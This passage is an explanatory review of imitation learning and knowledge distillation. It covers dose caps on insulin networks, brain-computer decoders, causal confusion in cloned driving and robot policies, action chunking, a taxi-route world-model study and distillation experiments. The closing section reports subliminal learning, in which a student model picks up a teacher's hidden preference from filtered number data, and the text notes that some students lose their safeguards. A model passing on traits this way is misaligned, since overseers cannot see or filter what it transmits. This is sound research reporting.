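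The absence of serious adverse events among six people is weak evidence of safety. Even if 39% of users had such an event in their first week, there would be a 5% chance that none of the six did. With 15 people in a 20-hour session, there would be the same 5% chance of seeing no events if 18% of users had one during a session.

It may be more natural to think in days of use. Suppose a network has a fault that causes a dangerous overdose once a year for the average user, or once every ten years. The chance that a trial would include at least one such overdose is:

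| Trial | Total days of use | Fault once a year | Fault once in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network, 15 people | 12.5 | 3% | 0.3% |
| Miniature AIDANET at home, 6 people | 42 | 11% | 1% |
| AIDANET, 34 people | 408 | 67% | 11% |
| AIDANET At Home, 40 people | 1,120 | 95% | 26% |

The last row assumes each person uses AIDANET for one of the two four-week phases. The calculation also assumes the fault is equally likely at any time and in any participant. If it occurs mainly during stomach bugs or marathons, or in people the trials exclude, the chances are lower. Yet if 100,000 people used a device with the rarer fault, it would cause about 10,000 overdoses a year.

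Researchers would also have to recognise that the network caused the overdose. People with diabetes have episodes of low blood sugar on every insulin delivery system, so one more might not stand out.

### Querying the original and capping the dose

The builders can test rare events before they happen to patients by running the network and the original program on millions of simulated situations. They can then find the situations where the two differ most and add them to the training data. If a patient does have severe low blood sugar, the builders can run the preceding readings through the original program. If it would have given the same doses, the copying did not cause the low.

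Patient simulators make this search possible. One developed for testing insulin controllers has 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) and also simulates sensor errors. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, an October 2026 paper on such tests, explains that established simulators like this one represent glucose and insulin dynamics in a physiologically interpretable way. They contain what researchers know about how insulin works, so the builders' understanding of the patient matters here as well as their understanding of the source.

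A network fitted to patients' records could easily mislead builders who used it in place of such a simulator. People usually take insulin when they eat, so in the records a large dose often comes just before a rise in glucose. A network could forecast well from such data and still get the effect of an extra dose wrong, much as the imitator in the hospital example could treat a marker as a cause. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* proposes testing whether fitted "digital twins" of patients respond plausibly to changes in insulin and carbohydrate before anyone relies on them.

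Averages across virtual patients can also hide failures. If 290 out of 300 spend 1% of their time below 70 and the other ten spend 20%, the average is only about 1.6%. Zhang, Han and colleagues make this criticism in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (2026) and designed a controller that gives particular weight to the worst outcomes.

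Their system also has a fixed safety layer that brings any dose outside programmed limits back within them. Other artificial pancreas designs have a separate safety module that can reduce a proposed dose if it predicts danger. Fixed limits work whatever the network outputs, and engineers can check them without understanding the network. If the cap is 0.2 units per five-minute dose and the network outputs 20 units, the system delivers 0.2.

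A cap on single doses does not prevent a series of doses that are each moderately too large. At 0.2 units every five minutes, the pump could still deliver 2.4 units in an hour, which may be far too much for a small child who hasn't eaten. A tighter cap would prevent this but leave too little insulin for a large meal. Designers can reduce this tradeoff by also limiting the total over several hours, or by making the cap depend on current glucose.

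This safeguard suits insulin because doses lie on a single scale and researchers know that high doses cause low blood sugar. Electrical stimulation of the hippocampus has no such scale for its effect on memory. Engineers can cap the current to protect the tissue, but a stimulation pattern well below the cap could still impair memory.

### Decoding movement from an assumed intention

A movement decoder reads the firing of neurons and moves a cursor or robotic arm as the user intends, but it doesn't replace a brain circuit. If the user can move normally, researchers can record arm movements and neural activity together and fit the decoder to the paired recordings. With a paralysed user, they have no movements to record and must assume what the user intended.

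Merel, Carlson and colleagues (2015), in *Neuroprosthetic decoder training as imitation learning*, show that this amounts to imitation learning. The decoder is the policy, the neural activity and the cursor's current position are its inputs, and the assumed intention takes the place of the expert's action. They reinterpret an earlier method called ReFIT in these terms:

1. A monkey reaches for targets with its own arm, and researchers fit a first decoder to its neural activity and hand movements.
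2. The monkey then controls a cursor through that decoder, which makes mistakes.
3. The researchers assume that the monkey always wanted to go straight to the target. They keep the speed of each recorded cursor movement but rotate its direction to point at the target.
4. They refit the decoder to the neural activity and these corrected movements.

Merel and colleagues describe the resulting improvement in cursor control as dramatic. Step 3 is essential because a decoder refitted to the uncorrected movements would learn to reproduce its own mistakes. The procedure resembles DAgger, except that the researchers' guess about what the user wanted takes the place of the expert.

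Knowing that an arm should move toward a target isn't enough to determine how each joint should move, so Merel and colleagues used a standard optimisation program to calculate the best joint movements for a given goal. They tested this on a simulated monkey arm with 26 joint angles, which had to reach for a wand and touch it with thumb and middle finger. Control improved after a small number of reaches. The estimates of how the simulated neurons encoded each joint's movement quickly became good for the shoulder, which almost every reach used. They improved much more slowly for some finger joints, and least for the small joints near the tips of the thumb and middle finger.

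A brain-computer decoder trained on reaching can be efficient for that task, but its good performance there could hide poor control of joints that reaching hardly uses. A person who learned to reach for objects with it might find it unreliable when trying to button a shirt.

These simulations also made training easier than it would be with a person. The researchers generated the artificial neural activity from a calculated intention and then used that same intention as the right answer in training, so their assumption about the user was correct by design.

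Merel and colleagues tested two ways in which the assumed intention could be wrong. When the true intention always differed from the assumed one by a fixed rotation, the decoder learned to compensate and control was as good as before. When they added random variation to the intention, control worsened gradually, even when the variation was as large as the intention itself. Errors that depend on the situation are more worrying. For instance, a user might always steer around a cup that the training program treats as empty space. The researchers speculate that moderate errors of this kind would do no more harm than random ones, but the two tests don't establish that.

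Training a decoder can be dangerous when it moves a real arm, as can using DAgger on a real road. Merel and colleagues suggest two remedies from other research. The computer can blend its own calculated movement with the decoder's at first and gradually withdraw this help, or a second system can take over whenever it detects that the decoder's next movement may be unsafe. Both remedies require the computer to have access to the goal of the movement.

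### Drift and recalibration

Like a memory implant, a decoder has to work despite drifting signals. An electrode may shift slightly and pick up different neurons, or the same neurons may start to respond differently. Merel and colleagues assumed no drift, which they considered reasonable for a short training period, but the assumption is much less reasonable for a device that somebody uses for years.

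Their theory still helps to explain why recalibration involves a trade-off. They compared methods by regret, meaning the total extra error over *K* reaches compared with the best fixed decoder:

| Method | How it updates the decoder | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-the-leader | Refits to all data so far | log *K* |
| Gradient descent | Makes a small correction after each reach | √*K* |
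| Moving average | Blends the old decoder with one fitted to recent data | *K* |

The average extra error per reach shrinks towards zero with the first two methods, but may never do so with the moving average, because that method keeps discarding useful old data. The simulations produced the same ranking.

Drift can reverse this ranking. Suppose a decoder has learned from 980 reaches when an electrode shifts, and the user then makes 20 more. The new reaches are only 2% of the data, so follow-the-leader will still mostly fit signals from before the shift. A moving average that gives each new reach 10% weight would have reduced the influence of everything before the shift to about 12% (0.9²⁰). Merel and colleagues acknowledge that a moving average may be useful when the neural signals change. They also cite theory showing that some versions of gradient descent can keep regret near √*K* if the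 total drift is limited.

But a faster update also lets bad data change the decoder more quickly. If the user is distracted for 20 reaches, the moving average will largely replace a good decoder with one fitted to data from those reaches. Designers therefore need to know roughly how quickly the signals drift, which may differ between patients and electrodes.

All of these methods also require data on what the user was trying to do. During a calibration session, the computer shows a target and can treat it as the user's goal. At home, the computer has no direct information about whether the user wants the lamp or the glass of water. It could treat whatever the user eventually selects as the goal, but if drift caused a wrong selection, the decoder would train on its own error. Asking the user to repeat a calibration task avoids this problem but takes time and effort.

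Users can usually tell when a movement decoder needs recalibration because the cursor goes the wrong way. Drift is therefore more of a nuisance than a hidden danger, unless the decoder controls a robotic arm and the first sign of drift is a movement that could injure someone, such as knocking over a hot drink.

### Whether anyone can still ask the source

These differences affect what builders can do when an imitator meets a situation that its recordings didn't cover:

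| | Insulin controller | Movement decoder | Memory implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Original control program | User's intended movement | Healthy step from CA3 to CA1 |
| Can builders get its answer in a new situation? | Yes, by running the program | Only if they know the user's goal | Not if the circuit is damaged |
| What shows that an output was wrong? | Glucose readings, after a delay | The user sees the movement | Perhaps nothing until the person fails to remember |
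| Can a simple limit prevent the worst outputs? | Largely, by capping doses | Partly, by limiting speed and force | It can limit current, but not a harmful pattern |

The original insulin program can be wrong, so a copy can match it perfectly and still recommend the wrong dose. In the exercise example, both would recommend two units, which is too much, and only the later glucose readings would reveal the problem. Insulin researchers therefore benefit from checking separately whether the copy matches the program and whether the patient is doing well.

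The insulin controllers may soon lose part of the first check, which compares the copy with the original program. Kovatchev told Consultant360 that the next step is for the network to learn from the person wearing it and adapt. TrialX's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* describes a trial that adds a dosing component trained by reinforcement learning, meaning that it learns from the results of its actions instead of from an expert's answers. Such a system might handle meals or exercise better than the original program. But once a network is meant to give different doses from the original, a difference no longer shows that something has gone wrong.

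## Laboratory experiments on behavioural cloning

Driving systems and robots trained by behavioural cloning can match an expert's recorded actions closely and still fail once they take control. Some fail because the recordings contain no examples of recovering from a mistake. Others rely on a cue that predicts the expert's actions in the recordings but is useless when the expert is no longer in control. Researchers found most of these failures by changing something, such as a car's position or one of its inputs, and observing how the system responded.

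### Learning to steer in five minutes

Around 1990, Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described ALVINN, a network that learned to steer a modified Chevy van by imitating a human driver for about five minutes. It received a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and learned to output the person's steering direction.

Pomerleau trained neural networks to steer a van using recordings of a person driving. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the recordings had no examples of returning there from the edge. Pomerleau created these examples in software. From each camera image he made 14 others, shifted by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, to show the road as it would look from a van that was out of position. For each new image, he calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. Networks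 trained in this way drove on a dirt road, a bicycle path and a two-lane highway, for up to half a mile at a time.

The driver never demonstrated these recoveries. Pomerleau derived them from his knowledge of how a road looks from different positions and how a van responds to steering, without needing to understand the driver.

Pomerleau trained one of his networks on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right side. The network drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, when the ditch was on the left. He examined its internal units and found that they detected the road only weakly and that the network steered mainly by the ditch. The shifted images could not have prevented this, because the ditch moved with the road in all of them.

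### Braking because the brake light is on

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied this kind of error systematically. They illustrate it with a car that has a dashboard light which comes on when the driver brakes. A network that receives images of the road and the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. If the builders cover the dashboard, the network has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives better with less information.

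An invented example shows why the worse driver scores higher on held-out recordings. In 1,000 frames, a person starts braking five times and stops five times. The light shows whether the person was braking a moment ago, so a network that follows the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in only ten frames and is 99% accurate. A network that looks for pedestrians might be wrong in 3% of frames. The first network does better on recordings of a human driver because the human's braking turns the light on. But when that network controls the car, the light comes on only if the network brakes, and the network brakes only if the light is on, so it never starts braking.

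De Haan and colleagues gave some networks the expert's previous action as an extra input. In two simulated control tasks this was a number, and in three Atari games it was a small symbol on the screen. All the networks had almost no error on held-out recordings. In the tasks the researchers highlight, the networks with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never performed as well. In Pong, they had a lower held-out error than the others but scored worse when they played.

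*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these environments were simplified, since the researchers had inserted the misleading cue themselves. However, ordinary inputs can have the same effect. de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without a record of the car's recent positions:

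| | With recent positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out error (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Recent positions are useful because they show how the car is moving, but they also show what the driver has just been doing. The network that received them predicted the driver better than the one that did not, but had nearly twice as many collisions. The number of collisions varied widely, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The training had already included deliberate disturbances that should help with recovery, but these evidently did not remove the problem.

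### Changing one input at a time

The most direct test for causal confusion is to change only the suspect input. For example, an engineer could switch on the brake light while the road is clear. A human would keep driving, so an imitator that brakes is using the wrong cue.

This is easy once somebody suspects the light. For cases where nobody knows which input is misleading, de Haan and colleagues train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it can act on any subset. With 20 inputs there are about a million subsets. The researchers then use one of two kinds of intervention to choose between them:

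- They run the network, pick out the situations where its different versions disagree most, and ask the expert what to do in those situations.
- They let versions with different subsets perform the task, and estimate from their scores how much each input helps or hurts.

Asking the expert in this way reportedly took far fewer queries than DAgger. The second method needs no expert, but someone must be able to score the results, and bad versions must be allowed to fail, which is reasonable in Pong but not when driving on a road.

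A previous output is sometimes a legitimate input. The MIMO model uses each CA1 neuron's own recent spikes, which affect whether that neuron fires again. But the same input could make the model look accurate on recordings even if it responded poorly to signals from CA3. Builders could check this by measuring how much accuracy the model loses without the recent spikes.

### Many versions of the same problem

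Later researchers found causal confusion in more realistic systems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several examples. A driving network that receives the car's speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped. A robot that receives its own history may repeat its last action. General-purpose robots may base their actions on the camera's position and ignore the instruction.

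Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. The paper describes a case in which a network can reproduce part of its target exactly by copying one of its inputs. Copying then solves the training problem perfectly, however many demonstrations there are.

Querying the expert during training is a general remedy, but it is resource-intensive. Without it, each version of the problem has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, for example, presents a method that needs neither an expert to query nor a chance to run the imitator during training. This works because the method's designers know in advance that the previous action is the misleading cue.

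Some researchers reject the term "causal confusion" and attribute the failures to feedback, which takes the imitator into situations the expert never met. Builders could remove a cue to address causal confusion, or record more situations to address feedback. Under either explanation, an imitator may do well on held-out recordings and then fail in use.

### Committing to several actions at once

Partly because of causal confusion, most robot builders give their networks only the latest one or two camera frames. Most also use action chunking, in which the network predicts a series of perhaps 15 actions. The robot carries out the first several without using any new images, and then the network predicts another series. The insulin programs described earlier, by contrast, deliver only the first dose of each plan. Engineers normally expect frequent feedback to improve control, so the success of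 chunking needs explaining.

Zhang and colleagues use stability to explain why an imitator can do better by correcting less often. In a stable system, a small disturbance might shrink by 10% a step if left alone. An imitator whose corrections are slightly wrong might turn this into 10% growth. If it corrects at every step, the disturbance will be about 2.6 times as large after ten steps. If it makes one bad correction and then leaves the system alone for nine steps, the disturbance will shrink to about 43% of its original size.

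To rule out explanations based on human habits, one experiment used a computer-controlled expert that had no memory and received complete information about a simulated robot arm, which had to hang up a tool. Carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved the robot's success rate, while merely predicting more actions in advance made much less difference. Robot arms are often stable in the required sense because a low-level controller holds them to each commanded position. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without this stability, chunking was disastrous.

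Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that robots can get much of the benefit without committing to anything. They had robots choose a new action at every step, but from an image several steps old. They also tried picking the age of the image at random each time. Success rates in simulation included:

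| Tasks | Latest image, one action | Chunks | Older image, one action | Images of random age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |

An older image may help because people take time to react. In the Libero recordings, the image from about half a second earlier predicted a person's action better than the current one did. An older image may also help because it comes from before the robot's latest errors, so it looks more like the recordings.

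This doesn't fully explain the Robomimic results, where chunks did better than any single delay. Lazzati and colleagues argue that a network trained on chunks learns to predict each action from images of many different ages, and that using all of these predictions works like combining the predictions of several networks. They then combined several separately trained networks, which raised success on Transport from 12.6% to 41.5%. They also tested a real robot arm on three tasks, with 50 attempts per method. Using images of random age worked at least as well as using chunks, and the robot did poorly when it used the latest image for one action at a time.

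### Demonstrators with a memory

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that chunking, or committing to a series of actions at once, mainly makes up for the robot's short memory. When people demonstrate a task, their next action often depends on what they have just done. For example, someone may pause for ten steps before picking up a table leg. The images during the pause all look the same, but the next action is to keep waiting in nine of them and to move in one. A network that always chose the more common action would wait forever. If it chose at random in those proportions, it would still be waiting after 30 steps about 4% of the time. With a long enough chunk, the robot can carry out the whole pause and then move.

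The experiments varied how many actions a robot committed to before using a new image, on four simulated tasks: assembling a table, pushing a T-shaped block, inserting a gear, and doing kitchen chores. With human demonstrations, committing to a moderate number of actions worked best, but with demonstrations from programs that had no memory, the robots did best when they used a new image for every action. Adding pauses, repeated adjustments and hidden plans to the table-assembly program made moderate commitment best again.

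They also tested whether chunking helps mainly by limiting the build-up of errors. If so, teaching the robot to recover from its errors should reduce the need for chunks. For each of five commitment lengths, they ran the table-assembly robot until it had failed 50 times. A person marked the moment each failed attempt began to go wrong. The researchers reset the simulation to that moment, had the scripted expert finish the task, and added 40 of these corrections to the training data. They did this three times for each of two experts, one with a memory and one without, so the same person marked 1,500 failures.

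The corrections reduced basic failures such as missed insertions. But with the expert that had a memory, they did not noticeably change which commitment length worked best. The robot still hovered over the table leg, repeatedly realigning itself. The corrections may have reinforced this behaviour, because the expert that provided them also paused and readjusted. With the memoryless expert, the best length became slightly shorter.

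A longer memory did help. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert that had a memory, the best long-memory robots succeeded 93.2% of the time and committed to fewer than four actions, while the best short-memory robot managed 90.6% with six. Zeng and colleagues then tried two real tasks. A two-armed robot had to shake exactly one pill out of a bottle, or slide a slip of paper into a bag barely larger than the paper. Successes out of 20 attempts were:

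| Frames the robot receives | Pill, 2 actions at a time | Pill, 8 actions | Bag, 2 actions | Bag, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 12 | 16 |
| 8 | 18 | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| 12 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 13 |

For robots that committed to two actions, increasing the memory from two frames to eight raised successes from 22 to 35 out of 40, which is unlikely to be chance. There is weaker evidence that long memory with short commitment beats the usual short memory with long commitment (35 successes against 31).

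### Why the chunking studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the amount of data. Zhang and colleagues trained their tool-hanging robots on 50 or 100 demonstrations, and Lazzati and colleagues used 50 per task in Libero. Zeng and colleagues mostly used 200 or more. When they used only 100, even the robot that copied a memoryless expert did best when it committed to four actions at a time. So the groups agree that accumulating errors matter when data are scarce.

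The amount of data may also explain why they disagree about memory. Lazzati and colleagues write that robots given a full history usually perform very poorly, and suspect that such robots need far more demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues found that long-memory robots that used a new image for almost every action did relatively badly with 200 scripted demonstrations and very well with 1,000. Causal confusion from history may therefore be less of a barrier than it seemed in 2019, at least for builders who can collect enough data.

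There is still disagreement about whether chunking helps more when the demonstrator depends more on the past. Lazzati and colleagues found little relationship between the two across the 90 Libero tasks, but they measured dependence by how much better an older image predicted the next action. A person who pauses for an unpredictable time might depend heavily on the past without scoring highly on that measure.

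Committing to a sequence of actions also creates a safety risk that these success rates barely reflect. A robot that carries out ten actions at ten per second cannot respond for a second if someone puts a hand in its way. A robot that uses half-second-old images has a similar problem. Zeng and colleagues note that none of their simulated tasks was inherently unpredictable. Even so, robots that responded at every step did better when the expert had no memory, because they could adjust when a part slipped.

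### Demonstrations with deliberate disturbances

Zhang and colleagues also tested their proposal to add noise to some of the expert's demonstrations. The method resembles Pomerleau's shifted images, but the expert supplies the correct response, so the builders don't have to calculate it. On HalfCheetah, one round of demonstrations recorded this way worked about as well as DAgger.

When noise is added to demonstrations, the recording has to contain the action the expert chose, not the noisy action the robot carried out. Zhang and colleagues got catastrophic results when they trained on the noisy actions with large disturbances, but training on the expert's choices under the same disturbances improved performance. Some demonstrations also have to be free of noise, because the disturbed ones drift away from the path the expert would normally take.

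Zeng and colleagues tried the method with their scripted expert with a memory. Moderate noise raised the success rate at some commitment lengths, but poorly chosen amounts lowered it. The noise didn't clearly change the best commitment length. They don't regard this as a clean test, because a disturbance can also make it harder to infer what an expert with a memory is trying to do.

### The taxi network's map

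Robots that repeat actions or follow the wrong cue fail visibly, but it is harder to tell whether an imitator has the right internal model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues tested this with taxi routes through Manhattan. They generated routes between real pickup and drop-off points in three ways, then trained networks to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far.

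"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (Vafa et al., 2024) tested neural networks trained on routes through Manhattan. The most accurate network, trained on randomly wandering routes, chose legal turns 99% of the time. But the street maps reconstructed from the networks' routes bore little resemblance to Manhattan, and route planning broke down when detours were introduced. The paper concluded that the networks' internal models were incoherent.

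Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network trained on wandering routes and found an accurate map. From its internal activity they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To check that the network used this information, they altered its representation of the taxi's position to place the taxi next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network then output, in at least one ride, the turn that would have completed the journey from the false position. The evidence for streets was good but weaker. When they activated an intersection and supplied a turn, the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 76.6% of streets.

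Researchers traced the failures to the network losing track of where the taxi was. The network stores 4,516 intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. If the signal for the current intersection weakens, the pattern for another can interfere, and the network may choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but impossible at the taxi's real position. Intersections with similar patterns usually allow the same turns, so most of these mix-ups do no harm.

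The signal weakens most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1% of those in rides like the training rides, but 5.4% of those in the longer rides used to reconstruct the map. In the detour test, the researchers replaced three quarters of the network's choices with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. That turn usually led away from the destination. The network made an illegal turn in 25.6% of rides with detours, compared with 8.5% of the longer rides without them. Removing the interference from the network's activity lowered the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

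The two explanations call for different remedies, though a passenger would be equally lost under either. If the map is wrong, builders would need to teach the network the streets. If the network loses track of its position on long rides, they could train it on longer rides or have it stop when the position signal gets weak. In the training run that Beckmann and colleagues followed, the network learned which turns were legal before it learned to track its position precisely. Builders who stopped training once legal-turn accuracy levelled off might therefore get a network that easily loses track of its position.

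### Orbits and the right amount of memory

The orbit study is harder to reinterpret in this way because Vafa and colleagues obtained forces from the network by training it further, rather than inferring its physics from its mistakes. Those forces followed no single law. If the network had already contained a usable representation of Newtonian forces, the results should have been more consistent. The test shows only that the further training did not draw on such a representation, which may still have existed.

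Other networks trained on sequences, including the Othello network and Liu and colleagues' orbit network, have acquired usable internal models. The orbit network did so partly because Liu and colleagues limited its input to the most recent positions.

That limit is consistent with the robot experiments, in which a longer memory helped, because the sources differ. The planets' current positions and velocities determine where they go next, so the network doesn't need a long history. A person's next movement, however, may depend on how long they have already waited. Builders therefore need to know roughly how much memory the source has, as they do for the mathematical guarantee about linear sources.

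### What perturbation tests detect

Held-out recordings rarely include situations in which the taxi network loses track of its location. Forced detours create many more of these situations, so a tester would typically see an illegal turn within about four rides. Changing a single input, such as the brake light, can reveal whether a driving network relies on it. No number of ordinary recordings would show this, because the light and the braking always occur together in them.

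Held-out error can also be a poor guide to which version of a robot to use. Many builders deliberately train past the point where this error is lowest, because their robots often perform better that way. But Zeng and colleagues found that, on the pill task, the latest saved version of a network had a success rate up to 40% lower than an earlier one. They cite reports from two robotics companies suggesting that held-out error predicts performance well with enough data, so this problem may shrink as datasets grow.

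Perturbation tests have limits. The tester has to choose what to change and know the right response. Pomerleau's shifted images covered errors of position but not a ditch on the wrong side. A failure doesn't reveal its cause, as the two explanations of the taxi network show. An extreme test may also exaggerate the danger in normal use, since few taxis have to turn away from their destination three times out of four.

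### What simulated tests leave out

In most simulations, time stops while the network computes. A real robot may keep moving, so its position can be slightly different by the time it acts. Lazzati and colleagues had to start computing each action before the previous one had finished, which added a delay of one step to every method they tested. Gao and colleagues point out that a camera can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain.

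Results on the same task can also differ between simulators. Zeng and colleagues tested block-pushing in both Drake and ManiSkill. In Drake, a longer memory helped robots that used a new image for every action. In ManiSkill, a longer memory also favoured committing to fewer actions at a time, but overall success fell substantially. They suspect that ManiSkill's sparse, brightly lit images made different situations look alike. A builder who used only one of these simulators could have reached the wrong conclusion about a real robot.

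Failures in simulation also have no lasting consequences. The human-correction test depended on returning to the exact moment before each mistake, which is impossible once a real bottle has cracked or a hand has been injured. Gao and colleagues note that a real failure may leave a robot in a state from which it cannot continue its original plan.

Trials on real robots avoid some of these problems but usually cover few conditions. Zeng and colleagues ran all their pill and bag tests during the same five hours each day to limit changes in lighting, so the success rates are a poor guide to how the robots would perform at night.

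## Laboratory experiments on distillation

Researchers can run thousands of prompts through a language model without risking physical damage or injury, so they can test distillation far more thoroughly than they can test robots. Many student models do well on the intended task without matching their teachers closely. Some also acquire traits that nobody meant to copy, and others lose safeguards that they had before training.

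### What the student learns from

Suppose a teacher sorts photographs of mushrooms into edible chanterelles, poisonous jack-o'-lanterns and poisonous fly agarics. For one photograph, it gives these classes probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%. If the builders record only the top answer, the student gets the label "chanterelle", just as it would for a photograph that the teacher was 98% sure about. The full probabilities also show that the mushroom could well be a jack-o'-lantern.

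Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, use the standard loss, which combines the correct label with the teacher's probabilities:

(1 − α) × [−ln *q*(correct label)] + α × Σ *pⱼ* ln(*pⱼ*/*qⱼ*)

Here *p* is the teacher's probability for each class, *q* is the student's, and α sets how much the teacher counts. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the student matches all of the teacher's probabilities. For the mushroom photograph, three possible students would score as follows:

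| Student's probabilities | Loss on the label "chanterelle" | KL divergence from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 29%, 1% | 0.36 | 0 |
| 70%, 1%, 29% | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.02 | 0.74 |

Training on the label favours the overconfident third student and treats the first two the same, although the second has confused the two poisonous species. Training on the probabilities instead favours the first student.

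Before comparing the two sets of probabilities, builders often make both more even by raising a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 4, the teacher's 70%, 29% and 1% become about 47%, 37% and 16%, so the unlikely classes have more influence on the student's training.

Builders who have only the teacher's text train the student to give that text a high probability. Text can still carry some of the teacher's uncertainty. If the teacher picks its answers at random according to its probabilities, builders who ask about the photograph ten times will get about seven "chanterelle" labels and three "jack-o'-lantern" labels, rather than the single label they would get by asking once.

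### Accurate students that don't match their teachers

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how often student and teacher networks gave the same top answer on new inputs. With a small network that read handwritten digits, agreement passed 99% once the student had enough examples. With a larger network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80%, even though the student had the same design as the teacher and so could in principle have copied it exactly.

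Some of these students were more accurate than their teachers. This was possible only because they sometimes disagreed with their teachers, since a perfect copy would have the same accuracy. When the researchers added more training images, the students agreed with their teachers more often but became less accurate.

Agreement can also be misleading, because two accurate models will often agree without either having copied the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students to imitate a different teacher, and these often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. The best method they tried for copying a group of five networks reached 86% agreement, but much of that may be because the student and the group were both usually right.

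The training process was the main obstacle to getting a student to match its teacher. In one experiment, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the images used for training, and on 83% after nearly 17 times as many passes through the data. Agreement reached almost 100% only when the researchers started the student close to the teacher's final weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Starting it from the teacher's initial weights made no difference.

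The distilled insulin controller, by contrast, gave almost the same doses as its source. So a distilled system can have high fidelity, but builders have to measure fidelity separately from accuracy. In language models, fidelity and accuracy can be almost unrelated. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation made students match their teachers more closely than ordinary training did, but that students with a closer match were not reliably better at the tasks.

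### Copying the teacher's mistakes

If students improve without matching their teachers, something other than the teachers' knowledge may be helping them. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested this by comparing distillation with two controls, using 4,189 models trained on images, sounds and text. In the first control, students had the same starting weights as the teacher but trained without it. In the second, students trained with the distillation loss, but the researchers replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class, which contain no information.

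In the experiments below, student and teacher had the same design. The figures are the best average accuracy across the settings the researchers tried:

| Task | No teacher | Teacher's probabilities | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 200 classes | 64.0% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| Spoken words | 87.0% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| Next character in Shakespeare | 57.4% | 58.3% | 57.8% |

In two of the three tasks, students did best with a teacher that assigned equal probability to every answer. Equal probabilities probably help by discouraging the student from becoming overconfident. The real teacher improved accuracy only in the Shakespeare task.

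Where distillation did make students more like their teachers, it mostly increased agreement on the teacher's wrong answers. In the Shakespeare task, agreement rose by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong and by just over 2 where it was right. Larger students copied more of the teacher's correct answers and more of its mistakes, but the increase with size was much steeper for mistakes.

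Part of this imbalance probably arises because there is more disagreement to remove on the inputs the teacher gets wrong. Suppose a student trained without the teacher agrees with it on 90% of the inputs the teacher gets right and 40% of those the teacher gets wrong. If distillation removed half of the disagreements in each group, agreement would rise by 5 points on the right answers and by 30 on the wrong ones. Errors may therefore be no easier to copy than right answers. The result still shows that an accurate student may share its teacher's particular mistakes, and comparing the two models' answers won't reveal the mistakes they share.

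### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a preference from data that seem to have nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe and adapt their experiment:

1. Researchers train a model to favour a particular animal.
2. This model, the teacher, writes sequences of numbers.
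3. A filter removes anything that refers to the animal.
4. A student trains on the remaining numbers.
5. The researchers measure how strongly the student favours the animal.

The student comes to favour the teacher's animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits can pass across as well.

Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting as the same model. A toy model with two adjustable weights, *a* and *b*, shows how it could work. Its output on number prompts is *a* + *b*, and its preference for owls is *b*. Both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises *b* to 1, which also raises its output on number prompts to 1. Training a student with the same starting weights to output 1 on number prompts raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each. The student's preference for owls is then half as strong as the teacher's,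 although its training data never mentioned owls. If the preference depended on a third weight instead, the same training would not change it.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, which suggested that builders could avoid the problem by choosing an unrelated teacher. Tang and colleagues' results weaken that conclusion. They trained thousands of small language models under many settings and counted the students that favoured the animal more than every control student did. The controls had trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

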